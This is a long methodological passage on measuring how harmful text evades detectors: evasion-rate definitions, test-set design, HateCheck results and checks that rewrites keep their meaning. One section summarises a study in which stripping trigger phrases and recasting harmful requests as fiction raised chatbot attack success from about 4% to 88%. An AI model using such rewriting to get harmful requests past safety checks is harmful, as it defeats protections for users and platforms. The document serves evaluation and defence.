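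The correction can also reverse a ranking. Against a second verifier, Mistral-7B's more elaborate rewrites had a flip rate of 90.03%, compared with 57.10% for GPT-4.1's, but their valid rates were 15.11% and 51.66%, respectively. A developer who relied on the flip rate would have judged Mistral-7B the more dangerous rewriter. However, the claims in this test state checkable facts such as dates, and deciding whether a veiled insult has survived a rewrite is much harder.

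A valid evasion rate also depends on its denominator. Dividing by all 900 flagged texts measures the rewriter and the detector together, because a rewriter that often changes the meaning lowers the rate. Dividing by the 750 valid rewrites comes closer to measuring the detector alone. If a much worse rewriter preserved the meaning of only 75 texts and the detector missed 22 of those, the rate would still be 29.3% over valid rewrites, but 2.4% over flagged texts.

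*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses valid texts as the denominator, with no plain baseline. The researchers trained a model to write toxic Chinese replies to discussion prompts, then divided each detector's misses by the number of replies that a separate judge considered toxic. This keeps harmless replies from counting as evasions, but the resulting rate doesn't show how often the model failed to produce a toxic reply. From the same 1,361 prompts, the model produced 725 toxic replies after one stage of training and 1,055 after the next, while the average miss rate across seven detectors rose from 59.51% to 68.36%. If each prompt yielded one reply, the share of prompts that led to a missed toxic reply rose from about 32% to 53%. Most of that increase came from the model producing toxic replies more often.

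### Graded scores and averages

Judges often score how much of its meaning a rewrite keeps, rather than marking the meaning as kept or lost, so the evaluator has to decide how to count partial success. Jian and colleagues, whose test has language models rewrite disguised Chinese posts, count it in two ways. To steer the rewriting, they give each text a score from 0 to 1 for how recognisable the harmful intent remains, multiply it by 1 if the detector missed the text or 0 if it didn't, and average the results. For their published success rate (ASR@Readable), they count a missed text in full if its recognisability score is at least 0.5 and not at all otherwise.

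If a detector misses all 100 rewrites in a test and each has a recognisability score of 0.5, the graded rate is 50% and the binary rate is 100%. If every score falls to 0.45, the graded rate drops to 45% and the binary rate to zero. The binary rate is easier to interpret because it is a share of texts, whereas a graded rate of 50% could mean that half the rewrites are perfectly clear or that all of them are half clear. But the binary rate depends heavily on the cut-off, so it is sensible to publish it at more than one.

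A fall in the detector's average harm score does not measure the evasion rate, because the average can drop from 0.95 to 0.75 without any text scoring below a threshold of 0.7.

The method of averaging can change the result more than any of this. Test sets usually contain groups of similar texts, such as many posts built on the same euphemism. Suppose 80 of 100 rewrites use one familiar disguise, which succeeds 10% of the time, and the other 20 fall into four groups of five, each using a different, rarer disguise that succeeds 80% of the time. The evasion rate is 24% averaged over texts and 66% averaged over the five groups. The average over texts better estimates how much gets through on a platform, if the sample matches what people post there. The average over groups shows how well the detector handles a typical kind of disguise, but a single text moves the rate of a five-text group by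 20 points.

Jian and colleagues sorted their 5,002 texts into 229 such groups. In their main results, the figure for each category of harm is an average over groups, while the overall figure is an average over texts. Averaging the category figures therefore gives a slightly different number from the overall figure, even when each category is weighted by its size.

### Four constraints on a successful disguise

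Adversarial texts are texts altered to make a model err. Morris and colleagues proposed four kinds of constraint on these texts, one of which is that the alteration keeps the meaning. In their definition, an alteration succeeds if it makes the model err and meets the constraints that suit the situation.

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it | Does it apply to semantic evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
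| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" | Always |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" | If errors would put readers off |
| Overlap | The characters or words stay close to the original | Scrambled spelling, such as "5umm3r's" | No |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect an alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee" | If the sender is also deceiving the readers |

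A common measure of overlap is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Weed" is two edits from "w33d", and "summer" is four from "winter", but "died" is nine from "passed away". A limit of four edits would therefore accept the respelling and the change of season but reject the euphemism. That is backwards for a test of semantic evasion, which aims to change the words and keep the meaning. Morris and colleagues exempt paraphrase from the edit-distance constraint and recommend a limit for attackers willing to misspell. Measures that count shared words or phrases have the same defect.

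Applying the meaning constraint also requires deciding how much meaning must survive. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), whose categories Morris and colleagues built on, distinguishes an attacker who must get one particular piece of content through from one who may send anything of the right type. A person spreading a specific rumour is the first kind of attacker, and a spammer who would be happy with any advertisement is often the second. Flip rates and valid evasion rates suit the rumour because they compare each disguised text with its original. The spammer may have no original, in which case only a miss rate makes sense.

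Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, take the looser view of meaning, calling an altered text valid if people put it in the same class as the original. They surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine word-substitution methods, using only alterations that had fooled a model. Participants misjudged whether the review was positive or negative for 28.14% of the altered reviews and 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for perhaps 17 points. For harmful text, keeping the class isn't enough, because an insult rewritten to target a different group is still hateful but no longer means the same thing.

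How much non-suspicion matters depends on the readers. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to escape automatic matching. The viewers don't mind the visible cropping because they are in effect colluding with the streamer. Readers of algospeak are in much the same position. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues for judging attacks by what real attackers want, and someone posting an insult wants it understood, whether or not it looks odd. A phishing email, however, fails if the recipient suspects a trick. A dog whistle may have to pass separate tests with its in-group and with outsiders.

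Suspicion is also a matter of degree. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked people to rate film reviews from 1 (certainly written by a human without alteration) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the unaltered ones were suspicious. If every rating above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. The gap is 10 percentage points at both cut-offs. This gap is far more informative than the percentage for altered reviews alone, and an evaluator can measure it only by including unaltered texts in the survey.

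These results only partly apply to semantic evasion. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues covered word substitution, and Tonni and colleagues added a method that misspells words but left out paraphrase. Both also asked whether a computer had altered the text, whereas the recipient of a phishing email has to judge whether the sender is honest. A fluent paraphrase could seem unaltered by a computer and still make the recipient distrust the sender.

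The choice of constraints can affect an evasion rate more than the choice of attack. Morris and colleagues took TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms, and tightened its checks on meaning and grammar, using human ratings to set the similarity limits. Across five datasets, its success rate fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Part of the fall came from rejecting bad rewrites, but the stricter program also had fewer substitutions to try and may have missed some good ones. Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler had looked better than the older GeneticAttack because its constraints were looser. When both used the strict constraints, GeneticAttack's search method had a slightly higher success rate, 12.0% against 10.6%.

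### What a report has to state

Raw counts are the most useful thing an evaluator can publish. Unlike a single percentage labelled "attack success rate", the two-by-two table above and the judge's totals, V and K, let a reader calculate all six rates and choose the one that fits their purpose.

Along with its counts, a study should describe how it produced them. Chouldechova and colleagues list what readers need to know to compare jailbreaking studies, and the same list applies to semantic evasion: what counted as success, which harmful aims the test texts represent, the conditions under which the attacker worked, and how individual results were combined into one rate. The definition of success includes the detector's version and threshold, the judge's question and cut-off, and any requirement for the rewrite besides keeping the meaning. The conditions include what the rewriter knew about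 the detector and how many attempts each text received. The study should also report the detector's false positive rate at the same threshold.

A clear report of the invented test could read: "We drew 1,000 harmful English posts from user reports and rewrote each once, without access to the detector. At a threshold of 0.7, where it flags 2% of ordinary harmless posts, the detector flagged 900 of the originals. It missed 330 of the 900 rewrites of those posts. Two annotators agreed that 220 of those 330 kept the original meaning, so the valid evasion rate is 220 out of 900, or 24.4%. Of all 900 rewrites, 750 kept the original meaning. Rates are averages over posts."

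## Building a test set that separates words from meaning

The same detector can have very different evasion rates on different sets of texts, so the choice of texts matters as much as the choice of formula. An evaluator can't tell from disguised texts alone whether a detector relies on trigger words. The test set also needs harmful texts with trigger words, and harmless texts both with and without them.

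### Where disguised texts come from

Posts that users reported after a platform's filter let them through are the most realistic source, because people wrote them for actual readers. But someone had to understand each post and object to it, and few people will report a dog whistle that only sympathisers recognise. The filter also missed every one of these posts, so any other detector can only match or beat it on them, even if that detector misses more harmful text overall.

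Researchers outside a platform rarely see its user reports. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, used deleted tweets instead. They collected 13 million and removed every tweet that at least one of four classifiers flagged, which left 8.5 million. The collection seems rich in evasive wording. When they looked up offensive words in a word-similarity model, the first evasive substitute ranked eleventh on average, and third after they trained the model further on the collection. But they did not know why each tweet was deleted, so people would have to label the tweets before using them as a test set.

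People can also write texts to fool a detector. Of the 300 posts that Chance and Chang used, 141 came from DynaHate, a collection whose contributors tried to write posts that a hate speech classifier would get wrong. Such texts mostly reflect one classifier's weaknesses at one time, and contributors tend to repeat a trick that works. The texts also have no audience that needs to understand them. A high miss rate on them may be a poor guide to what ordinary senders get past the detector.

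Templates give the evaluator more control. A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "I hate ___", that a program fills with different words. The labels are usually clear and the evaluator knows exactly what changed, but the sentences are short and artificial. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, therefore adds colloquial cases written by language models. Templates can also be hard to translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out harmless uses of slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents, so it lacks some of the best examples of harmless text with a trigger word.

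Language models can rewrite thousands of texts cheaply, and the evaluator has each original. But the rewrites share the model's style, and *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors perform differently on machine-written and human-written hate, and perform worse on text from newer models. The choice of originals adds another bias. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) rewrote only texts that the target model had classified correctly. A test set built this way can measure a flip rate but not an overall miss rate.

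Rewrites can also lose much of the original content. Sultana and colleagues compared a simple rewriting method with a more elaborate one, using Llama-3-70B as rewriter, target and similarity checker. On text-message spam, the simple method succeeded 73.96% of the time and the elaborate one 63.54%. The researchers read the results and found that many of the simple method's rewrites were short fragments of the original that still received high similarity scores. The lost content probably explains some of the simple method's higher success rate.

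Using a model to select texts creates a similar problem. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* used language models to separate coded from ordinary uses of dog whistles and produced 16,550 high-confidence coded examples. These are valuable as real text, but the selection favours examples that a language model can recognise, so they will probably be too easy for a detector built on a similar model.

Every source has some bias, so each text should carry a label for its source. The evaluator should report results for each source separately, because an overall miss rate would depend on the mix of sources.

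### Crossing trigger words with harm

A matched design has four groups of texts, covering harmful and harmless meanings, each with and without a trigger word. In this table, the trigger word is "kill", and the examples and flag rates are invented.

| Harm | Trigger word | Example | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Present | "I will kill you on Friday." | 95% |
| Harmful | Absent | "Friday will be your last day alive." | 60% |
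| Harmless | Present | "Friday's exam will kill me." | 30% |
| Harmless | Absent | "Friday will be your last day at work." | 2% |

Including the trigger word raises the share of texts flagged by 95 − 60 = 35 points among harmful texts and 30 − 2 = 28 points among harmless ones. Harmful meaning raises it by 95 − 30 = 65 points when the word is present and 60 − 2 = 58 points when it is absent. This detector therefore responds about twice as strongly to meaning as to the word. The word still matters a great deal, since removing it from harmful texts raises the miss rate from 5% to 40%.

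A test set without the two middle rows would hide this. It would show a gap of 93 points between harmful and harmless texts, but could not separate the 35 points due to the word from the 58 due to the meaning. A word list containing only "kill" would do even better, with a gap of 100 points, even though it detects only the word.

The two middle rows alone are more informative but still incomplete. Their difference, 60 − 30 = 30 points, is the effect of the meaning minus the effect of the word (58 − 28). The English sentences that Sabadin and colleagues used roughly correspond to these two rows. On those sentences, the difference is 65 points for the large version of Qwen3Guard and −13 points for the word list, which means that wording affected the list more than meaning did. A 65-point difference could come from a detector that ignores trigger words or from one that reacts moderately to them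 and very strongly to meaning.

With 200 independent texts in each group, the word's effect on harmful texts (35 points) and its effect on harmless texts (28 points) each have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The margin on the 7-point difference between them is about 10 points, so the test would not establish that the word matters more in harmful texts. Cutting that margin to 7 points would take about 400 texts per group. Which effect is larger also depends on the scale. The word raises the flag rate by more percentage points for harmful texts, but it makes them only 1.6 times as likely to be flagged, compared with 15 times for harmless texts.

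The measured effect of a word also depends on the detector's threshold. At a low enough threshold, the detector might flag 99% of harmful texts with or without the word, so the word would seem to have almost no effect even if it raised the score a great deal. It is better to calculate the effects at several thresholds.

These subtractions work only if the texts are well matched. If the harmful texts without the word are also milder, part of the 35 points comes from the difference in severity. The substitute wording may also contain a trigger word, and "alive" could be one for some detectors. All four groups need normal spelling, or the detector might miss a text because of its spelling.

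Harmless texts with a trigger word are often the hardest to label. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the source of Chance and Chang's posts, reports that even members of a community may disagree about a reclaimed slur when the post doesn't make the writer's identity and intent clear. Chance and Chang used the majority label, which was "reclaimed" for about 59% of posts. Only two systems were more accurate than always answering "reclaimed", and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. An evaluator could first calculate the effects on texts with near-unanimous labels and then check whether including the contested texts changes the result.

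Harmful texts without a trigger word also vary a lot. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implicit hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds, and argues that simple classifiers can handle the shallow kind because its codes are now public knowledge. A classifier that flags 60% of harmful texts without a trigger word could be catching nearly all the familiar codes and missing most of the rest.

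### HateCheck and the dog whistle substitution test

*HateCheck*, the test suite that Sabadin and colleagues drew on, was an early attempt to build this kind of contrast into a test of hate speech detectors. To choose what it would test, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. They identified 59 candidate abilities and narrowed them to 29 by dropping any that needed context beyond a single text or had no agreed right answer, such as humour. Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful texts and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones.

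They wrote 3,901 cases, most of them from templates filled with the names of seven groups, and had five annotators label each case. They then removed the cases with weak agreement and all others from the same templates, which left 3,728. The cases averaged about nine words.

They then tested four detectors, including Google's Perspective API in December 2020. The paired tests are more revealing than its overall accuracy of 76.6%:

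| Paired tests | Hateful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| Strong negative or positive statements about a group | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Negation | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Slurs | 66.0% | 71.6% |

In the negation tests, Perspective API flagged harmless sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die" about as often as hateful ones, so meaning had almost no effect. It flagged harmless uses of slurs more often than hateful uses, but the two sets are not fully matched. The harmless cases cover only slurs that communities have reclaimed, while some of the hateful cases use slurs that Perspective API may not have recognised.

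The profanity tests have a similar flaw. Their hateful examples name a protected group, while their harmless ones are exclamations that mention no group, so a detector that looked for a swear word near a group name would do as well as the detectors tested. The good results therefore don't support Röttger and colleagues' conclusion that detectors can tell different uses of profanity apart.

HateCheck also tests implicit derogation, which demeans a group without openly abusive words. Perspective API flagged 85.0% of these cases, compared with 98.6% of explicitly dehumanising ones. The drop was about 20 percentage points for two classifiers that Röttger and colleagues trained. They caution that passing a test shows only that a detector lacks one weakness. A detector that handles these short sentences may still miss a longer or subtler disguise.

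In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues reused HateCheck's templates to test dog whistles. They took 237 hateful templates with a gap for a group's name and filled each gap with an ordinary name for the group, a slur or a dog whistle, such as "cosmopolitan" for "Jewish". This produced 7,665 sentences about Black, Jewish and transgender people. Perspective API scored the sentences for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity. Average scores were lower with dog whistles than with ordinary group names or slurs on all three measures and for all three groups.

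The experiment disguised only the target of the hate and left the rest of each sentence openly hostile. It shows that Perspective API gave lower scores when it did not recognise whom a sentence attacked. The scores for slurs support that explanation. Although slurs are more offensive than ordinary group names, they tended to score about the same or lower, apart from one notorious anti-Black slur.

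A lower score was not always a mistake. An insult aimed at "the coastal elite" can be antisemitic or just an attack on rich city dwellers, and HateCheck labels abuse of unprotected groups, such as capitalists, as non-hateful. The experiment also included no harmless sentences containing the same dog whistles, so it can't show whether a detector that caught the coded uses would also flag ordinary uses of "cosmopolitan". The results are average scores, so they don't show how many sentences would have passed a given threshold.

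### What current detectors still miss

Current language models do far better on HateCheck than Perspective API did in 2020. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models from Chinese developers in September 2026 and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones. The models scored between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 68.9% for Perspective API. HateCheck has been public for almost six years, so the models may have seen some of its cases in training, but a large part of the gain surely comes from better understanding of language.

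Detectors vary widely in how often they wrongly flag harmless texts that quote hate in order to reject it. Perspective API flagged 84.4% of them in 2020. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 flagged 93.75% on average, and the older model Flan-T5 flagged 84.81%. Wang and Song single out MiniMax M3.1 Flash's errors on quoted hate, but it flagged only 27 of 173 such texts (15.6%). On implicit derogation, Mistral's error rate in the 2025 test was 42.45% and Flan-T5's was 28.90%. Implicit derogation was not among Llama 3's 13 highest error rates, probably because the model flagged too much in general, not because it recognized implicit hate better.

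Wang and Song also looked for errors that high overall accuracy can hide. HateCheck has 421 templates that appear with the same label for all seven groups, and 325 of them are hateful. For each hateful template, they scored each group 1 for a miss or 0 for a catch and subtracted the average score for the other six groups. They then averaged these differences over all the hateful templates. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 treated "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

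Only the group changed between those two sentences, so a missing trigger word or harder sentence structure can't explain the difference. HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding that definition to the prompt did not reliably help. Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be chance.

Without matching, an evaluator would also have blamed the mention of Black people for errors that came mainly from slurs. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences that mentioned Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical templates, the excess was 3.6 points. Of the 13 errors, 8 were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

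Some of the remaining errors are arguably disagreements about labels. All four models got the same 26 cases wrong, and 24 of these were abuse aimed at individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these harmless because it tests only for hate against protected groups. A platform that also bans personal abuse would want a detector to flag them. An evaluator should therefore relabel a public test set under the policy the detector is supposed to enforce before using it.

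Success on short English sentences does not carry over to every language or kind of disguise. SEAHateCheck scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hateful texts caught. Models without extra training for the task often scored below 0.5 on implicit derogation and on replies that quote or denounce hate, while models with that training generally scored between 0.7 and 0.9. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often misreads hateful metaphors. Newer models may do better.

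Detectors also make different trade-offs on real coded text. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested how well language models find coded language in Chinese customer reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, Qwen2.5-7B's flags were most often correct, and DeepSeek-V3.2 best balanced catching coded reviews with avoiding false alarms. Many of these reviewers were only hiding a complaint, so the test measures how well models detect coded language, not how well they recognise harm.

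Other studies leave out the comparison that would show how much a detector depends on words. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) found that GPT-4 gave consistently high hate scores to anti-Muslim slurs. The researchers suspected that one hateful sentence would have scored lower without its slur, but they did not test this by removing the slur and rescoring the sentence. SoftHateBench, by contrast, can measure the effect of wording but not of meaning, because its main comparison includes no harmless texts.

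### Trigger phrases in chatbot safety tests

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that popular safety test sets depend too heavily on trigger phrases. They examined AdvBench and HarmBench, collections of harmful requests that researchers use to check whether chatbots refuse. Many of the requests contain phrases that make the bad purpose obvious, such as "steal confidential information" or "without getting caught". Someone with a real criminal purpose would have little reason to write that way.

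Many of AdvBench's 520 requests also repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter represented each request's meaning as a list of numbers and compared the lists, with a similarity near 1 meaning that two requests were almost identical. At a similarity cutoff of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. Removing duplicates at 0.9 left 207 requests. If duplicates always get the same response, a margin of error calculated from 520 requests is more than a third smaller than it should be.

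To test the effect of the phrases, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 replace them with neutral wording and move each request to a fictional setting, such as a game world. They sent the originals and the rewrites to ten chat models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The average attack success rate rose from 3.86% for the originals to 87.54% for the rewrites on AdvBench, and from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench. On StrongREJECT, a third test set that they had not used to design the rewriting, it rose from 3.54% to 88.06%. The scoring rule can't explain the increase, because a rewrite succeeded only if the answer was both unsafe and practical, whereas an original needed only an unsafe answer.

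These figures measure whether chat models gave harmful answers, so they are not miss rates for a classifier. A chat model might recognise a request as suspicious and still answer it, or refuse a request that a classifier would pass. The figures are still a good reason to check any classifier test set for the same phrases and duplicates.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that trigger phrases largely drive refusals. But each rewrite changed both the wording and the setting, so either could account for much of the increase. Testing two more versions of each request would separate the two effects, one with neutral wording in the original setting and one with the original phrases in the fictional setting.

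It is also unclear whether a request keeps its meaning when it moves to a fictional setting. GPT-5.1, which also judged the answers, compared each one with the original harmful aim and was told to rate it safer if the rewrite had lost that aim. If the answer would help someone do the original harm, the rewrite arguably serves the same purpose as the original. But a novelist or game designer might send the rewritten request for its stated purpose, while almost nobody would send the original innocently. The harm may then depend on what the sender plans to do with the answer, which a detector can't tell from the text.

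Three human experts reviewed 100 of the answers, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5.1's on safety 90% of the time and on practicality 94% of the time. This supports the scoring of the answers, but the experts did not check whether the rewritten requests kept their original meaning. A better check would mix the rewrites with genuine questions from novelists and game designers and ask people to pick out the harmful ones. If they couldn't, a classifier that passed the rewrites would have missed nothing a human reader could see.

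## Checking that a disguised text keeps its meaning

A detector should let through a disguised text that has lost its harmful meaning. Counting that text as an evasion raises the evasion rate even though the detector made no error. As a result, a rewriting program appears more dangerous when it destroys the meaning more often.

Disguising a text often ruins its meaning. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, ran 25 automatic attacks on toxic comments and collected 936,742 altered texts that had fooled a toxicity classifier. One attack changed the "incompetent idiots" running Seattle to "capable geeks", so the classifier was right to let the text through. Annotators found 88.5% of a sample of 200 still toxic, so roughly one in nine apparent evasions had lost its toxic meaning.

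Human rewrites can lose the original meaning too. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models reworded statements to fool a classifier, and other participants rated how well each version fitted a summary of the events. Before measuring the attacks' effect, the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human rewrites and none of the models'. Filtering first was right, because otherwise the comparison would have held the two groups to different standards.

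### Asking people

The most direct check is to show people both texts and ask whether they mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues did this for TextFooler and GeneticAttack, the two word-swapping programs whose success rates they compared. For each combination of program and dataset, ten raters judged each of 100 altered texts, rating from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. For example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

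The wording of the question put to raters affects the scores. Morris and colleagues avoided their crowdsourcing site's ready-made form, which asks how similar two sentences are, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Using that form would have inflated both programs' scores for preserving meaning.

Measuring an evasion rate requires a judgment on each text, not an average over a whole program, but individual raters are unreliable. In the study by Morris and colleagues, only about five of the ten raters, on average, chose the most popular of the five answers.

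Even specialists answering yes or no can differ widely in how often they see a change of meaning. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-processing researchers judged whether rewritten scientific claims kept their meaning. One saw a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%, though they did not all judge the same claims, which may account for some of the gap. If those two rates held for 100 rewrites that flipped a classifier's decision, one rater would accept about 95 as valid evasions and the other about 67.

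Raters also reject good rewrites that contain words they don't know. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), annotators checked 328 reworded household instructions and flagged nine as changing the task. They objected to substitutions such as "love apple" for tomato and "cackleberry" for egg, which are real but old-fashioned synonyms. Coded language is full of unfamiliar words, so an evaluator should give raters a glossary or recruit people who know the code. It takes a separate measurement to find out whether the intended readers understand the text without help.

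### Word overlap and sentence similarity

Human rating is slow, so most studies use an automatic score, at least as a first filter. The simplest one counts shared words. Take the sentence "We should fire him now" and two rewrites:

- "We should hire him now" shares four words with the original. The two sentences contain six different words between them, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.
- "It's time to let that guy go" shares no words with the original, so the overlap is 0.

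The first rewrite reverses the meaning and the second keeps it. Any threshold low enough to accept the euphemism also accepts the reversal.

Sentence embeddings capture more than shared words, but they can score sentences with opposite meanings as similar. A model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the evaluator calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Many of these models learn largely by predicting words from their context, and words with opposite meanings appear in the same contexts. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) give this as the reason a widely used model scored "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" at 0.90. It scored "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so tasty" at 0.89.

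Similarity scores are more likely to miss a change in meaning when the sentence is long, because each word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) includes a sentence of about 45 words about scholarship funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a program meant to catch rewritten instructions that no longer mean the same thing. The program flagged a rewrite only when its similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that Frias had designed to break the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the broken instructions scored between 0.832 and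 0.9997 and 15 faithful rewordings scored between 0.869 and 0.993. A threshold of 0.98, for example, would have rejected some faithful rewordings and still accepted at least one broken instruction.

This happens partly because reversing an instruction usually means changing only a word or two, while restating it in fresh language replaces nearly every word. In Frias's texts, the natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the full restatements about 0.06. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high overlap, the two best embedding models gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons. Embedding scores therefore do reflect meaning, but in ordinary text the change in wording affects them more. Frias's test sets are small, with ten pairs of sentences in each group and a single annotator, though the pattern fits the other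 examples.

In a test of semantic evasion, a similarity threshold will therefore favour disguises that stay close to the original wording, and may reject the euphemisms and hints that the evaluator wants to study.

Some evidence does favour embedding scores. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, used ratings of systems that rewrite rude sentences politely while keeping the content. In six of nine languages, an embedding score matched people's judgments of preserved content more closely than any of six language-model judges did. But the score also compared each rewrite with a polite version written by a person, which an evaluator of evasion will rarely have. Polite rewrites also probably don't often reverse the meaning. Protasov and colleagues suspect that their annotators favoured texts close to the original, in which case the score and the annotators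 shared a bias.

Similarity scores also tend to overstate how much meaning a rewrite keeps. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of rewritten legal sentences, most automatic measures regularly scored the preservation of legal meaning higher than people did. In an evasion test, this error inflates the success rate, because some texts that have lost their harmful meaning are counted as successful evasions.

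### Correcting a success rate with human ratings

Morris and colleagues asked people which changes preserved the meaning, and used the answers to set stricter limits on TextFooler. These limits cut its success rate from over 80% to under 20%. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and set the minimum between whole sentences at 0.98. Average human ratings of how well the meaning was preserved rose to 4.06, 3.94 and 4.18 on three datasets. The word limit accounted for most of the fall in success. On short film reviews, the stricter version succeeded 10.6% of the time, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 52.9% without the word limit.

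This remedy doesn't work well for semantic evasion. "Let that guy go" has no single word that replaces "fire", so there is no pair of words to compare, and a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 would exclude most real paraphrases.

Herel and colleagues corrected the attack's success rate afterwards, without changing the attack itself. Five annotators scored up to 100 successful rewrites from each test on a scale of 1 to 4, and a rewrite counted as keeping its meaning if its average score was at least 2.5. The researchers multiplied the ordinary success rate by the share of rewrites that people accepted to get the "real" attack success rate. The table shows results for TextFooler with two similarity checks: the usual Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and SPE, a replacement that Herel and colleagues built from trained classifiers. The share accepted is the published real rate divided by the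 published ordinary rate.

| Test texts | Similarity check | Success rate | Accepted by people | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive-language tweets | USE | 75.4% | 27% | 20.4% |
| Offensive-language tweets | SPE | 68.3% | 45% | 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | USE | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% |
| Hate speech tweets | SPE | 65.6% | 70% | 45.9% |
| Yelp reviews | USE | 90.5% | 8% | 7.2% |
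| Yelp reviews | SPE | 87.4% | 42% | 36.7% |

In all three cases, the attack with USE looks stronger before the correction and weaker after it. The corrected figures are rough because each depends on 100 texts. For offensive-language tweets with USE, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 27%. The corrected figures may also be too high, because the annotators judged whether the sentences had "similar meaning", which is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues warned against.

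People accepted only 27% to 70% of these altered tweets, while Zhu and colleagues' annotators accepted 88.5% of theirs. The attacks were different, and some of Zhu and colleagues' only misspelled words, which seldom changes the meaning. The questions also differed. Zhu and colleagues asked only whether the altered text was toxic, so a text could pass even if one insult had been replaced by a very different one.

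### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. "The mayor took bribes from three builders" entails "The mayor took bribes", but the second doesn't entail the first. Researchers have trained models to detect entailment, and running one in both directions is a stricter check than measuring similarity. The rewrite has added nothing if the original entails it, and has lost nothing if it entails the original. "We should fire him now" and "We should hire him now" differ by only one word, but neither entails the other.

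In an evasion test, it matters more that the rewrite entails the original than that the original entails the rewrite. A sender may surround a harmful claim with harmless chat. A reader still gets the whole claim, but a two-way check rejects the text because the original doesn't entail the chat. It makes more sense to require only that the rewrite entail the original and to record the other direction separately.

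Entailment suits statements that are true or false. Many harmful texts are threats, insults or invitations, so the evaluator must first turn them into statements such as "The writer threatens to hurt the reader". The model must also interpret the disguise correctly. If it interprets "let that guy go" as releasing a prisoner, it will reject a valid euphemism. A dog whistle's literal meaning doesn't entail its coded one.

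The models can be unreliable even on plain instructions. Frias tried one in place of the similarity score. It ranked faithful rewordings above broken ones 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% of the time on a set written separately, which is about as good as guessing. Validating the model on the first set alone would have greatly overstated its reliability. The second set had only 40 pairs, so the true figure for it could be anywhere from 36% to 71%.

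### Language models as judges

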